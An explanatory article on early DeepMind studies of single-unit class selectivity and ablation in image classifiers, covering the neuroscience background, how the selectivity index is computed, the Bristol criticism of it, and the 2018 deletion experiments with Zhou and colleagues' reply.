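# Early DeepMind studies of single-unit selectivity and neuroscience-style network analysis

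## Single neurons in brains and artificial networks before 2018

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns a task such as recognising objects in photographs by adjusting itself to examples. Its builders can read every number inside it and still not know how it arrives at its answers. Between about 2017 and 2019, several researchers at DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, studied this problem with methods from neuroscience and experimental psychology. They recorded the responses of single elements, deleted elements to see how the network's performance changed, compared whole populations of elements, and gave trained networks behavioural tests. The best-known result, reported by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, was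 that deleting an element that responds mainly to one class of image did no more damage to an image classifier, on the whole, than deleting one with no clear preference. The result attracted notice because neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers had both given most of their attention to the elements with clear preferences.

### Units, layers and ablation

The basic element is the unit, or artificial neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the networks of the 2018 study that function (everywhere except the output layer) replaced negative sums with zero, so a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … computes

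activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Units are arranged in layers. Those in the first layer take the image's pixels as input, and in the simplest design each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. The last layer has one unit per class (cat, ship, lorry), and the network's answer is the class whose unit has the largest activation. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made the method famous for photographs, has 8 layers and 60 million adjustable numbers.

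Most image classifiers of the period were convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small filter, often 3 by 3 positions, slides over the image and applies the same weights everywhere. This produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Morcos and his co-authors counted a whole feature map as one unit because all its entries come from the same filter.

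Training starts from random weights. A program gives the network labelled images and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Training accuracy is the share of those images the network classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the share it classifies correctly among images not used in training. A network that scores well on both has generalised, while one that scores well only on the training images has memorised them. Three public image collections recur in this literature: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (more than a million photographs in a thousand classes).

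Ablation in an artificial network is analogous to a lesion in a brain. The experimenter fixes one unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, without changing anything else, and uses the resulting drop in accuracy as a measure of the unit's importance. Neuroscientists can rarely do this cell by cell in a living brain. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) attribute this to technical constraints, which silencing neurons with light may eventually ease. In an artificial network, the experimenter can silence and restore each unit in turn, and has a record of every weight and training image.

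A lesion that does nothing visible is hard to interpret, though, and one of the DeepMind group had already worked on why. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, began from the observation that most strokes are silent and that silencing part of a brain area often leaves behaviour unchanged. In their simplest model two neurons represent a signal jointly, as the sum of their firing rates:

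estimate = r₁ + r₂.

In the model, the firing rates of two neurons are added to estimate a signal. If each fires 150 times a second, the estimate is 300. Removing one reduces the estimate to 150 unless the other doubles its rate. The remaining neuron does this immediately, without relearning, because the two inhibit each other and losing one removes the inhibition on the other. A simulated network of 32 neurons carrying two signals kept both intact after losing a quarter of its neurons, but temporarily lost one signal after losing half. A neuron can therefore contribute half of a healthy circuit's output, and removing it can still leave that output unchanged. Units within a layer of an ordinary image classifier do not inhibit one another, so they cannot compensate in this way, but removing a unit would also have no effect if other units in the layer carried the same information.

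### The search for preferred stimuli

The classical way to study a neuron is to find out what makes it fire. Its receptive field is the range of stimuli that make it fire or, more loosely, the one stimulus that makes it fire most. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 recordings from the visual cortex of cats became a model for this approach, and the work later won them a Nobel Prize. They found that some cells, which they called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. Further along the visual pathway, receptive fields are larger and more complex, and they depend less on incidental features such as lighting or viewpoint.

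On this view, the concept cell is at the far end of that progression. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One cell fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people, and such cells became popularly known as "Jennifer Aniston neurons". A patient sees only around a hundred pictures in such a session, so nobody knows what else the cell might have fired for. The researchers also couldn't remove the cell to check whether the patient still recognised Aniston.

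Neuroscientists had good reasons to study single neurons. In 1992 Kenneth Britten, William Newsome and others compared monkeys' judgements of which way a cloud of dots was moving with the firing of individual cells in a motion-sensitive brain area. Many single cells discriminated the direction about as well as the whole animal did. There was also a practical reason, since for decades experimenters could record only one or a few neurons at a time, which made cells with clear preferences more rewarding to study. In their review, Barrett and colleagues attribute the field's focus on such cells partly to this constraint, and they cite work suggesting that textbook examples such as simple cells are relatively uncommon even in visual cortex.

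### Mixed selectivity

In the 2010s, recordings from brain areas involved in decisions drew more attention to neurons that responded to more than one variable. Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues called this mixed selectivity in 2013. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of task variables, for instance to one picture only when the animal is doing one of two tasks. They analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects, and argued that mixed selectivity is useful.

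For example, suppose an animal must press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on, and its brain has one neuron for each light. Their activities, x for the left light and y for the right, are 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. A downstream cell that responds when a weighted sum ax + by exceeds a threshold cannot solve the task. The threshold must be at least zero for the cell to stay silent when both lights are off. To respond to either light alone, both a and b must exceed the threshold, but then a + b exceeds it too, so the cell also responds when both lights are on. Adding a neuron that fires only when both lights are on, with activity xy, solves the problem. The downstream cell can then compute x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise. A neuron with activity x + y would not help, because the downstream cell can already compute that sum. This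 is why Rigotti's group stressed nonlinear mixing. They also found that population responses were less varied on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which links the mixing to behaviour, though this is only a correlation.

Newsome, who had helped to show in 1992 how much one cell could do, also co-wrote the clearest demonstration of the population view, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), with Mante, Sussillo and colleagues. They trained two monkeys to judge either the colour or the direction of a cloud of coloured, moving dots, depending on a cue. Single neurons in and around the frontal eye field, an area that helps to control eye movements, appeared to carry the choice, the cue, the motion and the colour together. The researchers treated the activity of all their recordings (388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit) as one point moving through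 a high-dimensional space. They reduced the space to its 12 most prominent dimensions and used regression to find one axis for each of the four variables, which separated the four signals. The population carried the irrelevant signal as well as the relevant one, which counted against the idea that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches this area.

That evidence has two weaknesses. Most of the neurons were recorded in separate sessions, so the "population" is partly a reconstruction, and the colour signal in one monkey was too ambiguous to settle the question of filtering. The team also trained an artificial network on a version of the same task, and it reproduced the main features of the recordings. The way the network selected the relevant input could be understood only at the level of the whole population.

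Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, asked whether neurons fall into distinct types. They recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions using more than one sense, and found that task variables and response timing were distributed randomly across neurons, with no sign of categories. Morcos and Harvey (2016), in *History-dependent variability in population dynamics during evidence accumulation in cortex*, studied mice accumulating evidence as they moved through a virtual maze. They found that activity passed quickly between different sets of neurons and that several distinguishable patterns could represent the same amount of evidence, so explaining the accumulation did not require a fixed "left" group competing with a fixed "right" group.

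These findings did not rule out selective neurons. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear mixing in the two areas it compares, and *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) describes both purely selective and mixed cells in monkeys comparing numbers. But the recordings of the 2010s did undermine the habit of dismissing cells without clear selectivity as noise, since experimenters could decode task information from populations of them with high accuracy.

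### Cat neurons and sentiment neurons

Deep learning researchers adopted the older practice of studying single neurons at about the time neuroscientists were starting to question it. They looked for the images that most activated a unit, or synthesised such an image from scratch, a technique known as activation maximisation. The results resembled the textbook account of the visual system, with edges in early layers, textures in the middle, and something like whole objects near the end. However, many intermediate units had no describable preference.

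The best-known example of this work was the cat neuron. In 2012 Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a very large network on ten million unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos. They then searched the network for useful detectors and found one unit that responded strongly to human faces and another that responded to cat faces.

Two years later, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT studied classifiers trained to recognize scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. They collected the images that most activated each unit and asked online workers what those images had in common. Many units detected objects, such as beds and lamps, although the classifiers had been trained without object labels.

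In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI reported that a single unit in a neural network tracked whether a review was favourable. They had trained the network, which had 4,096 units, to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. Using that unit alone, they could classify film reviews as positive or negative with about 92 percent accuracy, compared with about 93 percent using all 4,096. They could also make the network generate positive or negative text by overwriting the unit's value as it wrote.

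The sentiment neuron study came closest to a causal test. It showed that the unit is enough to classify sentiment and that changing its value changes the output. Only deleting the unit would test whether the network needs it to predict characters, the task it was trained on. Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues had likewise measured sufficiency in 2014, counting how few selective feature maps were enough to reach a given accuracy. Engineers who wanted smaller networks routinely removed units and kept the ones that mattered, but they did not examine whether those were the interpretable ones. Reviewing this work in 2018, Morcos and colleagues concluded that no study of selective units had tested whether a unit's selectivity was related to its importance to the network.

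So the assumption that interpretable units are important rested mostly on plausibility. A classifier must represent "cat" somewhere, and the last layer could directly use a unit that is active only for cats. But the last layer takes a weighted sum over many units, so it can use a pattern spread across a hundred ambiguous units equally well. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a plain-language account of their study, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that highly selective neurons were a small minority and that nobody knew how important they were compared with the puzzling majority.

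### Neuroscience at DeepMind

DeepMind was unusual among AI companies in employing people who had spent years recording from brains or modelling them. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) set out the company's case for drawing on neuroscience. They argued that the space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, and that the human brain is the only proof that any of them works. Neuroscience can therefore suggest new algorithms and support existing ones that are also found in the brain. Their standard example of neuroscience suggesting an algorithm was DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which stores past experience and learns from it again offline, much as the hippocampus appears to replay the day's events. They treated biological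 plausibility as a guide, not a requirement, and were more interested in the brain's algorithms than in its cells.

Most of that review concerns ideas for building AI. A shorter passage proposes studying finished systems with neuroscience's laboratory methods, using artificial equivalents of single-cell recording, brain imaging and lesions, and calls this "virtual brain analytics". In the companion post *AI and Neuroscience*, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) also expected that studying artificial agents would help neuroscientists understand brains. Kim Stachenfeld, a DeepMind neuroscientist, told The Transmitter (2024) that neuroscience was one direction among several at the company, and that the group chose projects that might be useful to both fields.

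The four people behind the 2018 study fit that description closely. Ari Morcos had done the virtual-maze research on mice. According to AI Engineer's *Ari Morcos* profile, he received his doctorate in neurobiology from Harvard in 2016 and worked at DeepMind from that year until 2018. David Barrett, who had worked on the neuron-loss model, studied theoretical physics in Dublin before a doctorate at University College London's Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience and machine learning. The University of Cambridge's *Dr David Barrett* page also lists posts in Paris, Lisbon and Cambridge. Neil Rabinowitz came from hearing research. Neurotree's *Neil Rabinowitz* entry lists him as a graduate student at Oxford, then as a postdoctoral researcher at New York University from 2012 to 2015. While there, he led *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations* (Rabinowitz, Goris and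 colleagues, 2015), a study that attributed fluctuating responses in monkeys' visual neurons to a few signals shared across many cells.

Matthew Botvinick, the senior member, trained in medicine before taking a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. He left a professorship at Princeton for DeepMind in 2016, according to the Simons Foundation's profile *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D*. He was also an author of the 2017 review. To measure how strongly a unit prefers one class, the four adapted an index that physiologists had long used for neurons in monkey visual cortex.

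## Recording responses: how class selectivity is measured

To score a unit, Morcos and colleagues ran the test images through a trained network and averaged the unit's activation separately for each class. They then compared the highest of these averages with the mean over all the other classes:

class selectivity index = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

Here m₁ is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and m₂ is its mean activation for the rest. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class on average, and 1 if it is active for only one class. A unit that averages 2.0 for cats and 0.5 for everything else has an index of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. An index of s means m₁ is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times m₂, so 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of four to one and 0.9 to nineteen to one.

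The fraction comes from visual physiology, where m₁ might be a neuron's firing rate for a bar moving in its preferred direction and m₂ its rate for the opposite direction. Morcos and his co-authors cite a 1982 study by Russell De Valois and colleagues, who measured orientation and direction selectivity in the visual cortex of macaques. Researchers who record from face-responsive cells use the same fraction to compare faces with other objects. In *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, a score of 0.33 means a cell responds twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. The physiologists' versions usually compare two kinds of stimulus. In the DeepMind version, m₂ pools nine classes for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, and much of the later criticism is about this pooling.

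Physiologists also knew that noisy data inflate such indices. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, simulated ten noisy trials per direction for a cell with no orientation preference. A closely related index gave 0.58 instead of the true value of 0, because the analysis always treats the largest response as the preferred one, and in this case noise alone determined which response was largest. Picking the highest of 1,000 class means carries the same risk, particularly with ImageNet's usual validation set, which has only 50 images per class. The risk should be much smaller for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 1,000 test images in each.

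### Feature maps, negative values and dead units

For a feature map, Morcos and colleagues first averaged the activation over all positions, which discards information about where and how sharply the unit responded. An 8-by-8 map with an activation of 6.4 at one position and zero at the other 63 has a mean of 0.1, and so does a map with 0.1 everywhere. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) found fewer face-selective feature maps in a network trained on both faces and objects when they summarised each map by its mean than when they used its maximum.

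The index also requires non-negative activations. If m₁ is 2.0 and m₂ is −0.5, the formula gives 2.5/1.5, or about 1.67, which has no meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two means nearly cancel, the result can be arbitrarily large. This could not happen in the 2018 networks, whose activations were never negative before the output layer, but brain recordings can include negative values. In *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System*, Esfahany, Siergiej and colleagues (2018) measured changes in fluorescence that could fall below the baseline. Of 26,186 cells, they had to drop 663 with orientation scores below 0 and 1,871 with scores above 2.

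Shifting all the activations upwards until none is negative makes the formula usable. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) did this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* when they scored combinations of units. But the shift also changes the score. Means of 2.0 and 0.5 give 0.6, and adding 1 to both lowers the score to 0.33, although the difference between the means is the same.

A dead unit, one that is inactive for every image, produces 0/0. Morcos and colleagues gave such units a score of 0, and Leavitt and Morcos got the same result by adding a tiny constant (10⁻⁷) to the denominator. A score of 0 can therefore come from either an active unit with no class preference or a dead one.

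### High scores with little information, and the reverse

Selectivity scores are risky to compare between datasets with different numbers of classes, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most people would hesitate to call a unit class-selective if it responded equally to 100 of 1,000 classes and not at all to the rest. But if its response to each of those 100 classes is 1, then m₁ is 1 and m₂, the mean over the other 999 classes, is 99/999, or about 0.099. The index is therefore 0.901/1.099, or about 0.82. It is this high because m₂ averages the other 99 responses with 900 zeros. In a ten-class network, a unit that responds equally to just two classes scores 0.80. A score of about 0.8 can thus mean two classes in CIFAR-10 and about a hundred in ImageNet.

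Suppose a unit in a ten-class network averages 1.1 for five classes and 0.9 for the other five. Then m₁ is 1.1, m₂ is (4 × 1.1 + 5 × 0.9)/9, or about 0.989, and the index is about 0.05. Because the index uses only means, it is the same however much the unit's responses vary from image to image within a class. But if they hardly vary, you can tell from a single activation which half of the classes the image belongs to, and if they vary a lot, you can tell almost nothing. Some physiologists therefore report a second measure, d′, which divides the difference between two means by the typical spread of the responses. The 2026 recording study *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* uses both measures for face cells. For the unit above, d′ between the two halves of the classes is 4 if the spread is 0.05 and 0.2 if the spread is 1.

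Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low index, and they used mutual information as a second measure. This is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class C that comes from knowing the activation A:

I(C; A) = H(C) − H(C | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. An activation that narrows them to five leaves log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, so the unit with an index of 0.05 carries exactly one bit. The unit that responds to 100 classes in 1,000 carries at most 0.47 bits if it is simply on or off, despite its index of 0.82. A flawless detector for one class in 1,000 has an index of 1 and carries about 0.01 bits, because on nearly every image it only rules out a single class.

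The two measures also diverged in practice when the group trained CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the activity of each unit. The class selectivity of the feature maps fell while their mutual information rose, so the maps still carried information about class, but each spread it over more classes. The group repeated its deletion experiments with mutual information in place of the index and reported broadly similar results.

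### Selectivity by depth

Class selectivity rose from the early layers to the late ones in both the CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet networks, as one would expect of networks that start from pixels and end with one unit per class. This also fits earlier work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who found that a linear classifier could predict the class more accurately from deeper layers, though they used all the units of a layer together. Leavitt and Morcos excluded the output layer from their analysis because its units have to be class-selective for the network to classify images.

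The choice of measure may affect how steeply selectivity appears to rise with depth. Lado and Dobs compared four measures of face selectivity, and only the fraction-type index increased clearly with depth. By that index, up to 20 percent of individual positions within the feature maps were face-selective, compared with at most 3 percent by the other three. Part of that gap is presumably due to differences in the measures' conventional cut-offs.

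### The criticism from Bristol

The most detailed criticism of the index came from psychologists at the University of Bristol, including Jeffrey Bowers, who had earlier found units in small memory networks that responded to a single letter or word. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) applied several measures to the same units in AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. These measures included the DeepMind index and precision, which is the share of a unit's 100 most activating images that come from one class. The paper also introduced top-class selectivity, which is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from any other class does. A unit that separates its class perfectly scores 100 percent on this measure.

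| Mean score in AlexNet | Last convolutional layer | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Same index, for the second-best class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Top-class selectivity | below 0.25% | below 0.25% | below 0.25% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the index. If a score of 0.85 meant that a unit was selective for one class, the same unit could not score 0.83 for another. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, yet the most common class among its top 100 images was the orangutan, at 14 percent. This happens because of the dilution shown in the worked example. With 1,000 classes, a strong response to the runner-up adds only 1/999 of its value to m₂.

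Gale and colleagues also constructed artificial cases. A unit that responds to only one photograph of a cat has an index of 1, the same as a unit that responds to every cat. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but always slightly more to one class, has an index of 0.06 even though it separates that class perfectly. They suggested that these flaws in the index might help explain why the DeepMind group had found high-scoring units unimportant.

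Their main example from the network itself was a unit that seemed to detect monarch butterflies. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 95 showed monarchs. But its most common response to the 1,241 monarch photographs was zero, which it gave for 72 of them, and its other responses to monarchs were spread over its whole range. In a longer paper, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) treated units like this one as diagnostic tests, with hits and false alarms. A threshold high enough to admit only the top 60 images includes 59 monarchs and excludes the other 1,182. At the threshold that best balances hits against false alarms, more than 99 percent of the images above it are not monarchs. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision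 above 0.9.

The 99 percent figure makes the butterfly unit seem less selective than it is, because monarchs make up fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the photographs. Even a unit that detected every monarch and responded wrongly to only 1 percent of the other images would produce about 7,200 false alarms for 1,241 hits. The butterfly unit scored 0.82 on informedness, which is the hit rate minus the share of other images above the threshold. It must therefore have detected at least 82 percent of the monarchs, with at most 18 percent of the other images above the threshold. Its responses carry information about whether an image shows a monarch, though it is far from being a monarch detector.

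Top-class selectivity, by contrast, understates selectivity, as Gale and colleagues conceded. AlexNet's output units, which are trained to represent one class each, averaged only about 5 percent on this measure before their activations were converted to probabilities. Nearly all goldfinches activated the goldfinch output unit more than most other images did, but it scored only 8.4 percent because a few images from other classes outranked most of the goldfinches. The low figures for hidden units should therefore be compared with 5 percent rather than 100 percent. Even so, in networks with many classes, a high class selectivity index does not identify a "cat neuron". This criticism has less force for CIFAR-10, where each additional class that activates a unit lowers the index noticeably.

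### Selectivity for concepts

A unit that responds to wheels will be active for buses, bicycles and lorries, so it is selective for a feature but not for any single class. The DeepMind group said it had measured selectivity for classes, not features, and that its results might not apply to feature selectivity.

A method for measuring the second kind already existed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, about 1,200 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit they set a threshold that only 0.5 percent of its activations exceeded, enlarged its feature map to the size of the image, and kept the regions above the threshold. They then compared those regions with the regions marked for each concept:

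overlap score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region).

If the unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 2,000, and they share 300, the score is 300/2,700, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient because two regions of equal size meet it by sharing about 8 percent of their pixels. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

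In AlexNet, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and detectors for objects and parts were more common in the fifth. Human raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels in the fifth layer but only 37 percent in the first, where the collection had too few suitable concepts. A unit that responds to something the collection doesn't label gets a low score, however clear its preference is.

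Gale and colleagues tested the best "bus" unit in each of three networks on ImageNet's three classes of bus. On average, the units responded more to buses than to other images, but none reached the 75 percent precision that earlier researchers had required of an object detector. These results are compatible because a unit's activation can overlap with buses where they are present even if the unit also responds to many other things.

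### What recording leaves open

All these measures describe how a unit's activity correlates with the class of the input, and none of them uses the unit's outgoing weights. A unit active only for cats would have the maximum selectivity index even if its outgoing weights were all zero and it had no effect on the network's output.

Bau and colleagues demonstrated the same point for a whole layer. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them that preserved all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, which is good evidence that individual units match human concepts far better than arbitrary directions do. But the next layer could undo the mixing exactly, so the network could still give the same answer to every image, even with detectors for far fewer concepts.

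Comparing networks doesn't settle the matter either. Bau's group found that networks with more object detectors tended to do better on a new task, recognising human actions. Morcos and colleagues objected that the comparison used absolute counts of detectors, which would be higher in larger and deeper networks anyway.

Recording units one at a time can also miss information. Suppose two units are each on for half of the images in every class, but they are both on or both off when the image shows an animal, and only one is on otherwise. Each unit alone has an index of 0 and no mutual information with the class, but comparing the two always shows whether there is an animal. Esfahany and colleagues found a milder version of this in mice, where how sharply individual neurons were tuned to a direction of motion did not necessarily predict how well a decoder could read the direction from the population.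 An experimenter has to interfere with a unit to learn whether the network depends on it.

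## Deleting one unit: are selective units more important?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units are more important by deleting units one at a time from three kinds of image classifier and comparing the damage with each unit's class selectivity. The simplest classifier was a perceptron for the handwritten digits of MNIST. It had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and every unit in them took input from the whole layer before it. For CIFAR-10 they used an 11-layer convolutional network with 2,816 feature maps, 64 in the first layer and 512 in each of the last three. For ImageNet they used a 50-layer residual network, or ResNet, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, so signals can bypass the block. All the networks had learned from correctly labelled images.

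### The 2018 experiment

In every network, the group set each unit's activation to zero in turn, ran the test images and recorded how much the loss increased compared with the intact network.

The loss measures error and also reflects drops in confidence. For one image it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If deleting a unit lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, even though the network still gives the right answer.

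This produces one point per unit, with selectivity on one axis and damage on the other. The group summarised the points with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units on the two measures. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If selective units, such as cat neurons, were more important, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

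The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by deleting it was 0.095 in the MNIST network, where many highly selective units did almost no damage when deleted. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the less selective units tended to matter more. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective feature maps was no more damaging than deleting unselective ones.

Part of the −0.428 could come from pooling the layers. In all three networks, deletions did more damage in early layers than in late ones, while selectivity rises with depth. These two trends alone give a negative correlation across the pooled units, even if selectivity makes no difference within any layer. So the group also analysed each layer separately. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship between selectivity and damage. The later layers matter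 most for the argument about cat neurons because they contain the highly selective units, and the result there is weaker than −0.428 suggests.

Mutual information, used in place of the index, was also a poor predictor of importance overall, though it seemed somewhat related to importance in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

None of this means that all units matter equally, or that nobody can predict which ones matter, as Morcos and colleagues pointed out. Engineers who prune networks already had a good predictor, the L1 norm of a unit's filter, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights:

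L1 norm = |w₁| + |w₂| + …

A filter with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 has a norm of 3.5, the sum of the weights' absolute values. In their review later that year, Barrett and colleagues described the norm as one of the best signals of a feature map's importance, perhaps because it reflects how large the map's activations are. The 2018 group reasoned that if selectivity were also a good predictor of importance, selective units should have large norms. They found no correlation between selectivity and norm in the ImageNet network, and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network. This is weaker evidence than the deletions themselves, because two measures can each have a correlation of 0.7 with importance and still be uncorrelated with each other. The comparison only rules out that both are very good predictors.

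### Zero or the mean

Fixing a unit at any constant removes its information about the input, but the constant still enters the next layer's sums. Morcos and colleagues compared two constants, zero and the unit's mean activation, by deleting growing numbers of feature maps from CIFAR-10 networks. Setting the maps to their means (calculated separately for each position in the map) did more damage than setting them to zero, even though the mean leaves the next layer's average input unchanged. The team therefore used zero in all its experiments, as researchers who prune networks generally do.

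A selective unit shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit outputs 2.0 for cats and 0 for the other nine classes, so its mean is 0.2. Setting it to zero changes nothing for nine images out of ten. Setting it to 0.2 removes most of the unit's evidence for a cat in cat images and adds a little false evidence to every other image.

The same reasoning suggests that setting units to zero biases the comparison between selective and unselective ones. If a unit is already at zero for an image, deleting it can't affect the network's answer to that image. A unit that is active for a tenth of the images can therefore change at most a tenth of the answers. By contrast, a unit that always outputs 1.0 has an index of 0 and carries no information, but setting it to zero alters the next layer's sums for every image, and the later weights have adjusted to a constant 1.0. Setting it to its mean would do no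 damage. This effect could explain some of the apparent importance of unselective units, but the 2018 comparison between selectivity and damage used only zero, so it can't show how much.

### The paper and the blog post

The paper describes class selectivity as a poor predictor of a unit's importance. It says that highly selective units might be unnecessary and might even harm performance, and that studying networks through such units, or through the images that most activate a unit, might be misleading. It calls for further work on all these points, and on whether the result extends to selectivity for features.

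In the blog post of 21 March 2018, Morcos and Barrett wrote less cautiously that interpretable neurons "are no more important than confusing neurons". However, the experiment had not sorted units by how interpretable they were. A wheel detector, for example, is easy to interpret but would count as relatively unselective.

The paper goes further than the post by suggesting that selective units may be harmful, but the evidence for this was thin. A negative correlation between selectivity and damage means that deleting selective units does less damage than deleting unselective ones. Selective units would be harmful only if deleting them improved the network.

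### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in June with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then deleted units one at a time, much as the DeepMind group had, but recorded the change in accuracy for each class as well as overall.

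The main example is a unit in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. The images that activated it most showed beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

These figures are compatible because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images:

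overall change = (sum of the changes in all classes) / (number of classes).

A 23-point fall in accuracy on one class out of 365 lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Places has 200 validation photographs per class, so the network classifies 46 fewer photographs of youth hostels correctly, out of 73,000 photographs across all classes. Even if it stopped recognising youth hostels altogether, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 points.

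The bed unit was fairly typical of its layer. Deleting another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. The classes that lost the most accuracy usually matched what the unit seemed to detect. Each deletion also slightly improved accuracy on a few classes with no obvious connection to the unit.

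Randomly scattered mistakes would always make the worst of 365 results look bad, but they wouldn't produce drops of 10 to 50 points. If a deletion caused an average of one extra mistake per class, scattered at random, the worst-hit class would have about five extra mistakes, a drop of 2.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a control to test whether removing *any* direction from a layer would hurt some class as badly as removing a unit. They treated a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point, rotated the axes at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. This removes a little from many units instead of everything from one. In both AlexNet and the ResNet, deleting a single unit hurt the worst-hit class more than deleting a random direction did. Deleting a single unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that they magnified the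 scale a thousandfold to make it visible.

They then deleted several units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose loss would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Averaged over the classes, the first 5 deletions lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points and the first 10 by more than 40, in a network with an average accuracy of only about 50 percent. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Each class therefore depended heavily on a small number of the layer's 256 units.

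Averaging accuracy across classes hides much less damage to a single class when there are few classes. CIFAR-10 has ten, so a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, and losing a class completely could lower it by up to 10. If each selective unit in the later layers of DeepMind's CIFAR-10 network had been essential to one class, the original experiment should have shown it. It didn't, and a difference in training may be part of the reason. DeepMind's convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and when Zhou and colleagues added it to their AlexNet, deleting single units did less damage to the worst-hit classes.

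### Opposite minus signs

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much damage deleting it does. They recorded a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so a fall from 60 to 37 percent is −23. With this convention, a negative correlation between selectivity and the change in accuracy means that deleting more selective units does more damage. Morcos and colleagues had recorded damage as a positive number, so their negative correlation means that deleting more selective units did less damage.

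| Study | Compared with class selectivity | Correlation | More selective units did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Damage to overall performance | −0.428 | less damage |
| Zhou and colleagues, Places | Change in overall accuracy | positive | less damage |
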